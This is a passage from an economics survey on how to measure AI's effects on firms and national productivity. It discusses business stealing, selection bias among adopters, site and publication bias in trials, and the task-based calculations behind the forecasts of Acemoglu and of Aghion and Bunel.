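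One product category can also grow at the expense of another. Suppose clothing and kitchenware each sell 100 million yuan a month, and AI helps mainly with clothing. If clothing rises to 110 million and kitchenware stays at 100 million, the platform's total sales rise by 10 million. If shoppers instead pay for the extra clothes by buying fewer pans, and kitchenware falls to 90 million, total sales do not change. Comparing the two categories would show a 10-point effect in the first case and a 20-point effect in the second, even though total sales grew only in the first. This is the missing intercept problem, with categories in place of firms or areas.

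The extra spending may also come from outside the platform. A household that spends more on one platform must spend less elsewhere, save less or earn more. New sellers may have moved from another platform, and existing ones may list more of their stock on the platform with the AI tools. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Flagship Entry in Online Marketplaces*, found both lost sales and growth when brands opened official stores on a platform. The new stores took sales from other sellers of the same brand, but other brands may have gained because the platform attracted more buyers. The platform's sales data alone cannot show how many of those buyers came from its competitors.

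The number of new firms is hard to interpret for the same reason. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) reports that, after ChatGPT's release, areas it classes as high in AI gained about eight more small new firms per quarter than other areas, while fewer large firms started there. This may be progress if people with a good idea can now run a business with fewer staff, but the count of new firms doesn't show whether they produce more in total than the larger firms that would otherwise have started.

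Some evidence from another market suggests that AI can bring in new demand. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studies creators who sell images to order, before and after an image-generating model leaked. Orders and total revenue rose while the average price fell, mainly because of cheap personal orders rather than expensive commercial ones. This is consistent with people buying pictures they could not afford before. Even if some of them spent less on other things as a result, they still gained the pictures.

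### Sales, value and the missing data

Even new sales are not all value added. A shop that sells 50% more goods also buys about 50% more stock, and it may spend more on advertising and delivery. Quality may also fall. Cai, Lin and Szeidl (2023), in *The Effects of E-Commerce on Business Performance*, trained makers of writing brushes in Jiangxi, China, to sell online, in an experiment with nearly 800 firms. Firms that sold to consumers did better, but the quality of their brushes fell. Barwick and colleagues found better product and service quality among adopters of the AI system, so quality probably did not fall there.

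The most useful additional data would be records of everything households buy, online and in physical shops. Banks and payment companies hold much of this. If shoppers who get the AI version spend 3% more on one platform but their total spending does not change, the extra 3% came from other sellers or other kinds of goods. Following the same shoppers for a year would also show how many purchases AI had only brought forward.

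To study sellers' tools, the platform could randomise twice, as Cai and Szeidl did with bank loans. It would randomly set the share of sellers offered the AI system in each category, then randomly choose which sellers receive the offer. Researchers could then use shoppers' total spending to see whether one category grew by taking sales from another category or another platform. They would also need sellers' costs to calculate value added, and the prices buyers paid.

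### Better matches and fixed contests

AI could make shoppers better off even if none of them spends more. Suppose someone pays $30 for a coat worth $35 to them. With better search, they find one for $30 that is worth $45 to them. Sales haven't changed, but the shopper is $10 better off. New products can help in the same way if they are closer to what people want. Brynjolfsson, Chen and Gao (2022), in *Gains from Product Variety*, study this kind of benefit on a large digital platform.

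The search experiment gives some sign that AI helped shoppers find products that suited them better. Shoppers with AI-assisted search were slightly more likely to click on a product, and they looked at 1.5% fewer products before buying, though the evidence for that drop is fairly weak. Across the experiments, return rates did not rise and customer ratings did not fall, as they might have if AI had led people to buy things they didn't want. Sales figures don't measure the time shoppers save or how much better their purchases suit them.

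In other uses of AI by the same platform, one party's gain can be another's loss, as when applicants compete for a job on a hiring site. When a buyer asks their bank to reverse a card payment, either the buyer or the seller gets the money, so the 15% higher success rate for sellers is a loss for buyers, although it may also discourage false claims. Adverts on Google also compete for a limited number of places on the page.

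More accurate matching doesn't always help buyers, because sellers can change their prices in response. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products of different quality, in which an AI assistant recommends the two that suit each shopper best. In some cases the assistant weakens price competition, and both products on the platform become more expensive. In others, some shoppers are worse off even though the best product for them is on the shortlist and costs less than before. They buy a poorer product because its low price catches their attention, and the loss in quality outweighs the money they save.

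## Which firms adopt AI, and which get studied

Chinese sellers who paid for an AI system may have been about to expand anyway, and Spanish firms that adopted robots often already had advantages. Trials that assign a tool at random avoid this problem, but only some firms agree to host one, and researchers publish only some of the results.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firm used AI. The US figure was about 78%. In the same months, the US Census Bureau surveyed American businesses, and only 18% reported using AI in any part of the business, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

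Firm size explains part of the gap. The 18% figure weights all firms equally, and the share rises to 32% when Bonney and colleagues weight firms by number of employees. The rest of the gap probably depends on who answers and what they count as using AI. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that datasets capture different things, such as inventing AI or using it, and can lead to different conclusions.

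A loose definition of a non-user can also distort estimates of AI's effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, journalism and software development. Where employers didn't encourage chatbots, pay for them or train anyone to use them, 41% of workers had still used one at work. If a study counts these workplaces as non-adopters, its comparison group already gets some of AI's benefits, so the study will underestimate AI's effect.

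### What adopters were like beforehand

Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and older firms were less likely to. In the Census data, at least half of the very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, written for the European chambers of commerce, found that small and medium-sized firms lag behind in every country covered.

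The differences were smaller in Denmark. A firm twice as productive as another was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage chatbot use, and a firm ten years older was 1.4 points less likely. Together, the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard could observe explained only 1.3% of the variation within an occupation. Similar firms often made different choices, so researchers can find non-adopters that look like adopters. But a firm's records don't show its plans for next year, and those plans may be the reason it bought the tool.

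*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) gives the clearest picture of American adopters. It uses records of what 21,559 firms spent on AI, all of them customers of Ramp, which issues business cards and handles bill payments. It links this spending to headcounts that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The table describes adopters just before that point and non-adopters in December 2024.

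| | Never adopted | Adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of workers | 27 | 47 |
| Median growth in headcount over the previous year | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $110,346 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 25.9% | 54.2% |
| Share with venture capital | 9.5% | 34.0% |

If both groups had kept growing at these rates for two more years and AI had had no effect, the adopters would have ended up about 9% further ahead. A difference-in-differences study comparing them would report that 9% as an effect of AI.

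### Hiring at firms that pay for AI

To deal with this, Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms that had not yet started paying for AI but later did. Overall, the headcounts of earlier and later adopters had moved closely together before adoption. The researchers also separated light spenders, which initially paid an average of $2.78 per employee per month, from heavy spenders, which paid $33.67. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at heavy spenders was 10.2% higher than at the comparison firms. At light spenders it was 0.6% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

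The method works less well for heavy spenders. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, their headcount differed from the comparison firms' by more than chance would normally explain.

The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. Eighteen months after adoption, the estimated employment gain for heavy spenders is 32%. The average heavy spender had 27 workers, so it would have gained eight or nine more, at an average salary of about $126,000. It initially spent about $900 a month on AI, or $11,000 a year, which is unlikely to be the main reason for about $1 million a year in extra salaries. Many of these firms had probably raised money or won customers, then spent more on both staff and software. Comparing them with later adopters doesn't remove this bias if the later adopters had not yet raised their money.

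Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, which sells its services to firms like these, and the third works at Revelio. They conclude that their results count against predictions of broad job losses. But heavy spenders employed only about 5% of the workers at all the adopting firms. Weighted by number of workers, the 10.2% gain at heavy spenders and the 0.6% loss at light spenders nearly cancel. The loss is too uncertain to show that total employment stayed flat, but we can learn little from the 10.2% gain about most workers at firms with AI. This calculation also leaves out any workers the growing firms hired away from others.

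### Payroll records from Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly payroll records up to December 2024. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, and workers who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups of users already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their pay and hours hardly changed after that relative to the comparison group, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%.

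Similarly, workplaces that encouraged chatbots neither grew nor shrank relative to others. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark, but employers who adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. Either AI is not the cause, or employers of all kinds are hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work. Comparing workplaces cannot distinguish these explanations, because a cut that all employers made would not appear as a difference between workplaces.

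Humlum and Vestergaard address this missing intercept partly by arguing that adopters can affect other firms only by changing their own pay or employment, which the adopters did not do. This argument covers poaching of staff, but not cuts that firms make in anticipation of AI. The researchers also find that the exposed occupations have kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which is more useful evidence because it counts adopters and non-adopters together.

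Of the studies of adopters, this one deals best with prior differences, because it follows the same people for years before and after chatbots arrived. But the researchers had no company sales figures after 2022, so they could not test whether firms produced more. Firms may have done so, since 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Suh and Oh, by contrast, conclude that Korean workers mostly take the time as leisure. The payroll data also end before the more capable AI tools of 2025 and 2026.

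Chatbot users were more likely than others to move into a new occupation, and those who moved had earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Some of this may be due to AI, which can help newcomers do unfamiliar work. But people often change occupation because the new job pays more, so a fairer test would compare them with people who switched without using a chatbot.

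### Asking executives what AI did

Researchers can also ask managers about AI's effects. More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. They predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years.

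Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives what percentage change in revenue and employment came from their company's use of AI. Subtracting the employment change from the revenue change gave a productivity gain of about 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026.

This approach needs no comparison group because the executives estimate what would have happened without AI, but their estimates may be poor. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Forecasts also vary widely. American executives in the four-country survey expected a gain of 2.25% over three years, not much more than the finance executives expected in 2026 alone. The finance executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted an answer of "1 to 5%" as 3%, although the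 results held up when they converted the ranges differently.

Business stealing also affects these answers. Suppose two firms are the same size, and one uses AI to win 5% of the other's customers. The winner's finance chief reports a 5% rise in revenue from AI. The loser's finance chief reports no change, because that firm's own use of AI did not lose it any customers. The average answer is a gain of 2.5%, but total revenue has not changed. This is a real risk because Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains at firms that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers, and no clear advantage for firms that wanted to cut labour costs.

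The executives' answers may also miss some benefits. When asked directly about output per worker, the finance executives reported larger gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think the extra revenue may arrive later, and that some quality improvements have not yet raised sales. Lower prices would also hold revenue down. The executives may also be too optimistic.

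Other methods give larger numbers. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity at European firms by 4%, mostly at medium-sized and large ones. If AI users in the four-country survey also gained 4% on average, and all of that gain came from the 11% of firms that reported any change, those firms' productivity would have to be up by about 25%, which executives would surely notice. So either many firms made small gains that their managers overlooked, or the 4% includes some advantage that adopters already had. The samples also cover different countries, which may explain part of the difference.

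### Early losses and surviving firms

AI adopters can also do worse at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was common. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity, even though the firms had chosen to adopt AI. Productivity fell most at older plants, where about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

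McElheran and colleagues then used an instrumental variable to deal with selection, and the estimated loss grew to about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had staff with AI skills. The researchers say it does not represent firms that would have adopted anyway. Plants with and without such staff may also differ in other ways that affect productivity, in which case the estimate would include effects not caused by AI.

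Early adopters later grew faster than other plants. Between 2017 and 2021, greater use of AI was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity at younger plants, and with 0.8% more employment growth among firms of all ages. But these figures cover only plants that survived. Suppose ten plants of equal size adopt AI, and nine increase their output by 10% while one closes. The ten together then produce 1% less than before, but data on the survivors alone would show 10% growth. Part of the survivors' growth may also be business stealing, if the closed plant's customers switched to them.

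A study that ends during the early losses would underestimate AI's long-run effect, while one that follows only survivors would overestimate it. McElheran and colleagues also found much higher productivity at plants that did not use AI but belonged to a company that used it elsewhere. If AI caused that higher productivity, comparing plants that use AI with plants that don't would miss a gain that reached both.

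### An energy-saving programme at 111 sites

Places that host randomised trials may not be typical. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested how much this matters using 111 randomised trials run by electricity companies, with 8.6 million households in total. The trials tested reports, mailed by the American company Opower, that compared households' electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save.

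In the first ten trials, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households from these trials to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites, allowing for differences such as house size and electric heating. One method predicted 1.67% and another 1.92%. The true average was 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by between a third and a half. Nationwide, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

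Each trial was accurate for its own site, but the early sites were unusual. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with households that used a lot of electricity, and so had more to cut, before adding others. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later, and their customers responded less. Adjusting for household characteristics was not enough to correct for these differences.

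Hospitals show the same pattern. Two large trials in the 1990s found that an operation to clear a neck artery was effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had accepted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. Death rates were higher at other hospitals, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

Site selection can also make results too low. A firm that is keen to test new ideas may already use several similar ones, so the next one has less to improve. Randomised trials are still worth using despite these problems. Allcott found that results from trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-randomised estimates from the site itself.

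### Where AI trials take place

AI trials resemble Opower's early sites. Microsoft's Copilot trial used firms that had volunteered, and even among those, use varied widely. A trial also needs an employer that provides the tool and usually some training. In the Danish survey, where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% used one daily. Where employers did none of these things, the figures were 41% and 7%. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbots, and 29% of those also provided both a company chatbot and training, so only about one workplace in eight did all three.

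Trials also need a result that researchers can count, such as problems solved per hour or pull requests, and the quality of a lawyer's advice is hard to count. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined early studies and found that coding was the most common subject, in 13 of the 45. The average gain was about 22% for measures of quantity and 8% for measures of quality, although the difference could be due to chance. The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues found AI less helpful for work that needs careful judgement of a single case, such as tax strategy. Applying the average trial result to such work would probably overstate the gain.

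Suppliers are often partners in trials of their own tools, as Microsoft was for Copilot, because they have the licences and activity logs. They also have a reason to start where the tool works best. Opower had the same incentive, since a good early result helped it win the next customer. The results can still be accurate, and a supplier may know things about its tool that outsiders don't. But a supplier can choose which customers to approach, and readers seldom learn which ones it passed over.

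### Publication bias

Publication bias occurs when researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results than others, usually positive ones. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper about AI in software development, suggests that the bias is especially common in studies by companies that sell the tools, but does not test the claim. Surprising negative results can also attract attention, as METR's finding of a 19% slowdown did.

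Statisticians look for publication bias by comparing small and large studies. Chance affects small studies more, so some find large gains and others find losses. If the losses stay in a drawer, the small studies that remain will show larger gains than the big ones. Coupé and Wu tested for this with a straight line:

published estimate = underlying effect + *k* × standard error

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved a result. With no publication bias, *k* should be about zero. Coupé and Wu estimated an underlying effect of 7.4% and a *k* of about 1.5. On this line, the expected gain is about 7% for a very precise study and about 22% for one with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

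The average gain was 16.7% without any correction, and it was the same when Coupé and Wu replaced the standard error with its square, a common next step once the simple line has found an effect above zero. They prefer this figure and conclude that there is little evidence of publication bias. That seems too confident, because the line that gives 7.4% fits the data better by the measure they use to choose between their other models. But small studies may find larger gains because they use short tasks that suit AI, and then the difference would be real.

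Newer tests for bias are also mixed. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review of experiments on people working with AI that updates itself as new papers appear, ran two tests in October 2026. The first found that smaller experiments reported larger gains for people with AI over people without it, a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance. The second, which estimates how many studies are missing, found none missing. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no sign of bias among studies of whether AI helps people learn programming, but those studies measured learning rather than productivity.

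Carbonara (2025) reports that reviews of AI's effect on jobs and wages found no robust sign of publication bias either. This is easier to explain, because a finding that AI has not changed employment is interesting enough to publish.

Research on robots, which has had longer to build up, suggests that published studies of AI may overstate productivity gains. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found strong evidence that positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, the study found that robots had raised productivity only slightly, if at all.

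### Which way each bias points

The table sorts these problems by whether they make a study's estimate higher or lower than the effect on a typical firm.

| Direction | Source of bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Adopters were already growing faster | US firms that spend heavily on AI |
| Too high | The study leaves out firms that closed | US manufacturers, 2017 to 2021 |
| Too high | Trials take place at keen, well-supported sites | Opower's first ten sites |
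| Too high | Researchers choose tasks that are easy to count | Quantity of work rises more than quality |
| Too high | Positive results are easier to publish | Studies of robots |
| Too low | The keenest users refuse to work without AI | METR's second trial |
| Too low | Non-adopters use AI unofficially | Danish workplaces with no chatbot policy |
| Too low | The site already has a similar tool | Alibaba's library of standard replies |
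| Too low | The study ends before firms have adjusted | Older US plants |

These biases may not cancel out. The ones that raise estimates tend to occur together, because trials are easiest to run at a keen firm with a supplier's help and a task whose output is easy to count. The refusal to work without AI, which lowers estimates, has become a serious problem only recently, so it probably affected the early trials much less.

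Researchers could avoid the problem of unusual sites by choosing sites at random, but the sites have to agree to take part. In an earlier evaluation of job training in the United States, researchers had hoped to choose sites this way, but only 16 of the 200 they approached took part.

A trial of AI could handle refusals better. A national statistics office could draw a random sample of firms and offer free AI licences and training to a random half of them. It would then track every firm through tax and payroll records, including those that turned down the offer or never used the licences. The result would be the average effect of offering AI to ordinary firms, including the many that would make little use of it.

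## From task savings to national productivity: the calculations

Even a trial on a random sample of a country's firms would show only what AI does for the average firm. To forecast economy-wide effects, most economists start from the time AI saves on individual tasks and add up the savings with Hulten's theorem. Two of the best-known forecasts use the same version of this calculation, but one is ten times the other.

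### Adding up the savings

Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 30%. The country can now keep the same books and make everything else it made before with 0.6% of its inputs left over. If the spare people and machines do other work worth about as much as they cost, output rises by about 0.6%. With many tasks, the sum is:

TFP gain ≈ *s*₁ × *c*₁ + *s*₂ × *c*₂ + *s*₃ × *c*₃ + …

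Here *s* is a task's share of GDP and *c* is the proportion by which AI cuts its cost. The total is the affected tasks' combined share of GDP multiplied by their average cost saving.

Customers will probably buy more bookkeeping once it is cheaper, but the calculation can leave this out if the saving is small. Before the change, the last dollar people spent on bookkeeping was worth about as much to them as the last dollar they spent on anything else, so moving a few dollars from one to the other makes little difference.

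Business stealing also mostly drops out, because the rule adds up costs rather than sales. If a bookkeeping firm with AI takes a rival's clients, the rival's staff become part of the inputs left over. So *c* can come from trials that time a task, but not from studies of sales. Entering the 52% rise in sales among Chinese online sellers as a cost saving would count orders taken from other sellers as new output.

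The theorem also requires competitive markets and no spillovers. In a competitive market, prices are close to costs, so a worker adds about the same value in any job at a given wage. If a firm charges $150 for something that costs $100 to make, a worker who joins it adds output worth more than their wage, and one who leaves takes away more than their wage. The rule can then overstate or understate the economy-wide gain. It also misses any gain that one firm gets by copying another.

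### A gain of 0.66% in ten years

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule with four inputs. AI can affect tasks that make up about 20% of US GDP. Using it will be profitable in 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. AI saves 27% of the labour on such a task. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value added in these tasks, so the total cost falls by only 14.4%. (The trials measured working time, but a task also uses offices, computers and other capital.)

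4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is the total TFP gain over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. For someone earning $50,000, it would be worth about $330 a year by the end of the decade.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula and got 6.8%, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026, lists the inputs side by side. The last column of the table below shows what the 0.66% would become if each input were changed alone.

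| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | 0.66% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Labour saved on such a task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

The ratios multiply, so their contributions to the gap can be compared on a logarithmic scale. The share of GDP that AI can affect accounts for nearly half of the gap, the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective for a third, and the labour saving, the only input that comes from trials, for about a sixth. Labour's share differs slightly because Aghion and Bunel took the 57% from an earlier draft of the study they were answering.

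The 20% comes from research published in 2023 that assessed, task by task, whether a language model could greatly reduce the time needed. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. That study counted tasks rather than measuring their value, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that exposed tasks are spread fairly evenly across the economy. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, counts a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

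The 20% is probably too low now, because it reflects what language models could do in 2023. But multiplying 60% by a 40% saving is also doubtful. Researchers measured the 40% on short, self-contained tasks that suited the tools. A broader definition of exposure adds tasks where AI helps less, so it should lower the average saving.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about where AI is cost-effective. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises things in images, and is the share that was worth automating at the prices of the time. Keeping that figure for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. The share reaches about 50% in ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they had been doing, and about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

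When Aghion and Bunel varied each input across the range they found in the research, their estimate of AI's effect on annual productivity growth ran from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points. Better forecasts of AI progress might not narrow such ranges much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

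### Which trials supply the saving

Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two results: the 40% cut in writing time that Noy and Zhang found and a 14% gain for customer support agents. He left out the coding exercise because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it, at 56%, and used 25% for the support agents, the level their gains reached after a few months. The average of their three figures is 40%.

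Two or three studies are a weak basis for a national forecast. Coupé and Wu could convert 1,161 estimates from 41 studies into percentage changes in productivity. Their plain average is 26.2%, almost the same as Acemoglu's figure. It falls to 16.7% when they give precise estimates more weight and account for many estimates coming from the same study. Assuming that every study measures the same effect lowers it to 1.5%, but they consider that unrealistic because the studies cover tasks from coding to writing short stories. The table repeats the ten-year calculation with different savings.

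| Labour saving used | With Acemoglu's other inputs | With Aghion and Bunel's other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (three studies) | 0.98% | 6.8% |
| 27% (two studies) | 0.66% | 4.6% |
| 16.7% (Coupé and Wu's preferred average) | 0.41% | 2.9% |
| 7.4% (the same average after one of their corrections for publication bias) | 0.18% | 1.3% |

In every row, the right-hand figure is seven times the left-hand one. Even the smallest saving in the right-hand column gives a larger gain than Acemoglu's published result. More trials of the same kind could narrow the range within each column, but not the gap between the columns.

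The pooled average also only approximates the cost savings used in the formula. Someone who produces 17% more per hour needs 14% fewer hours for the same work, so the 0.41% should be about 0.35% if the average measures output per hour. Some of the pooled studies measure quality instead, and better quality may not reduce costs at all.

The average saving in the formula must also be weighted by spending. Suppose AI saves 10% on tasks worth 3% of GDP and 50% on tasks worth 1%. The simple average is 30%, but the weighted average is 20%. Coding is the most common subject of the pooled studies, but software makes up only about 2% of US GDP.

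### When the savings are large

Hulten's theorem holds for small savings. For larger ones, the answer also depends on how well one task can replace another, the elasticity of substitution (σ) that Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for the stages of software development. For a task with share *s* of GDP whose cost falls by *c*, the standard formula is:

gain = [1 − *s* + *s* × (1 − *c*)^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)) − 1

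When σ is exactly 1, this becomes (1 − *c*)^(−*s*) − 1. The table applies both formulas to a task that makes up 10% of GDP, assuming that all displaced workers find equally productive work.

| Fall in the task's cost | Share × saving | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Half | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 15% | 26% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 21% | 58% |

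The choice of formula matters little for savings of up to a half, which covers most trial results, but for a saving of 99% it matters more than anything else. Multiplying the share by the percentage saving is the most cautious method, because it assumes that people buy no more of the task however far its price falls.

The weak-link column (σ = 0.5) flattens because a task takes up less of a country's spending as it gets cheaper. A 90% fall in cost cuts the task's share from 10% to about 3.4%, so making the task another ten times cheaper adds only a few points.

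*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, uses this kind of weak-link model for three scenarios up to 2030. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by value of labour, people use it in 40% of cases, and each use lowers the cost by about 36%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. With labour at 60% of GDP, the simple rule gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%, while the full model gives 2.9%. In the extreme scenario, the simple rule gives 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%.

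Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so these figures show what would follow from an assumed pace of AI progress, not how likely that pace is. Their GDP figures, 8.3% in the middle scenario and 32% in the extreme one, are much higher than their TFP figures. This is because firms also buy more computers and data centres when AI takes over a task, and the extra capital raises output. That capital costs money, so TFP is the better measure of what AI adds for free. Comparing one forecaster's GDP figure with another's TFP figure can make similar views look far apart.

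### Infinitely productive software

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much GDP would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, unlimited output of all the tasks that software does now would raise GDP by only about 2%. With σ at 0.3, unlimited output of all the tasks of cognitive workers, whose pay Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise it by a little under a fifth. The gains are limited because total output still depends on the other tasks.

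These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the workers AI replaces produce nothing new. If those workers moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the gains would be about 4% for software and nearly 50% for cognitive work under the same assumptions. Weak links alone therefore don't keep the gains small, and much depends on what the replaced workers do next.

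Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same pace on the tasks already automated, US TFP growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of the growth, in their estimate, came from automating more tasks. This corresponds to the share of affected tasks in the task formula, the input on which Acemoglu differs most from Aghion and Bunel.

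They then projected growth with a model in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

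The historical estimate rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which of a list of tasks industries had automated in each period. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people on any given task. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the gap falls to 0.1 points.

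Weak links can also prevent a time saving from becoming a cost saving, as when a programmer writes code faster but the code still has to wait for a reviewer. Multiplying the time saved on one step by that step's share of GDP would then overstate the gain.

### Where the freed workers go

Suppose 100 people each produce $1,000 of output a week, and AI allows 95 of them to do the work of all 100. If the other five find jobs where they also produce $1,000, total output rises by 5%. If they produce only $600 each in their new jobs, it rises by 3%. If they stay unemployed, total output does not change, although output per hour worked rises by about 5%.

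Demand for the product determines how many workers have to move to other work. In the model Korinek and colleagues use, people buy more of a task when it gets cheaper, and this absorbs half the labour that AI saves by assisting workers. The other half has to move. If customers wanted no more of the task at any price, all the saved labour would have to move.

Syverson, in his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, expects that industries with slower productivity growth could absorb many of these workers, as factories once absorbed farm workers and services later absorbed factory workers. That keeps people employed but reduces the national gain, because more of the workforce ends up in jobs where productivity grows slowly. Past technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two, and the economy adjusted easily. Syverson is less sure it could adjust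 to an extra 5 to 10 points a year.

Korinek and colleagues' model includes a spell of unemployment for people who change occupation. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. But anyone who finds a job in another occupation immediately earns the normal wage there, even if their old skills are no longer useful. In reality, a software engineer who becomes an electrician would start near the bottom of the pay scale, so the model probably overstates what such people produce in their first years.

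### Why the estimates may be too low

Most trials add an AI tool to a job and leave the rest of the firm as it was. Early factories did the same with electricity. They replaced the steam engine or water wheel with an electric motor but kept the central rotating shaft that drove all the machines, so similar machines had to stand side by side. The large gains came only in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run separately and firms could arrange the machines as an assembly line. A trial of the electric motor in 1900 would have missed those gains because it would have tested the motor in a building designed for steam.

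Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast from past technology waves rather than from trials. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points a year in Europe during the electricity wave of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer wave that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual growth. This method includes the effects of reorganisation and new industries, which the task formula misses, but it relies on the assumption that AI will be as important as electricity or computers. Aghion and Bunel also warn that the companies that became dominant after the computer wave may have discouraged new firms, and that these companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

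The task formula leaves out new products, because a task that nobody did before has no share of GDP. For example, it gives no weight to a chart that a programmer makes with AI but would never have drawn by hand. Syverson notes that past productivity growth has always brought new products, and that these also create new demand for workers.

AI tools have improved since the two trials Acemoglu used, and better tools raise three of the formula's inputs at once: the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable, and the saving on each. Because the formula multiplies these inputs, doubling all three would raise the result eightfold, from 0.66% to 5.3%.

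The formula also gives a one-off rise in the level of output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of gain to the gain from the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but increased its growth rate only while people were adopting it. A technology that speeds up invention can raise growth for much longer.

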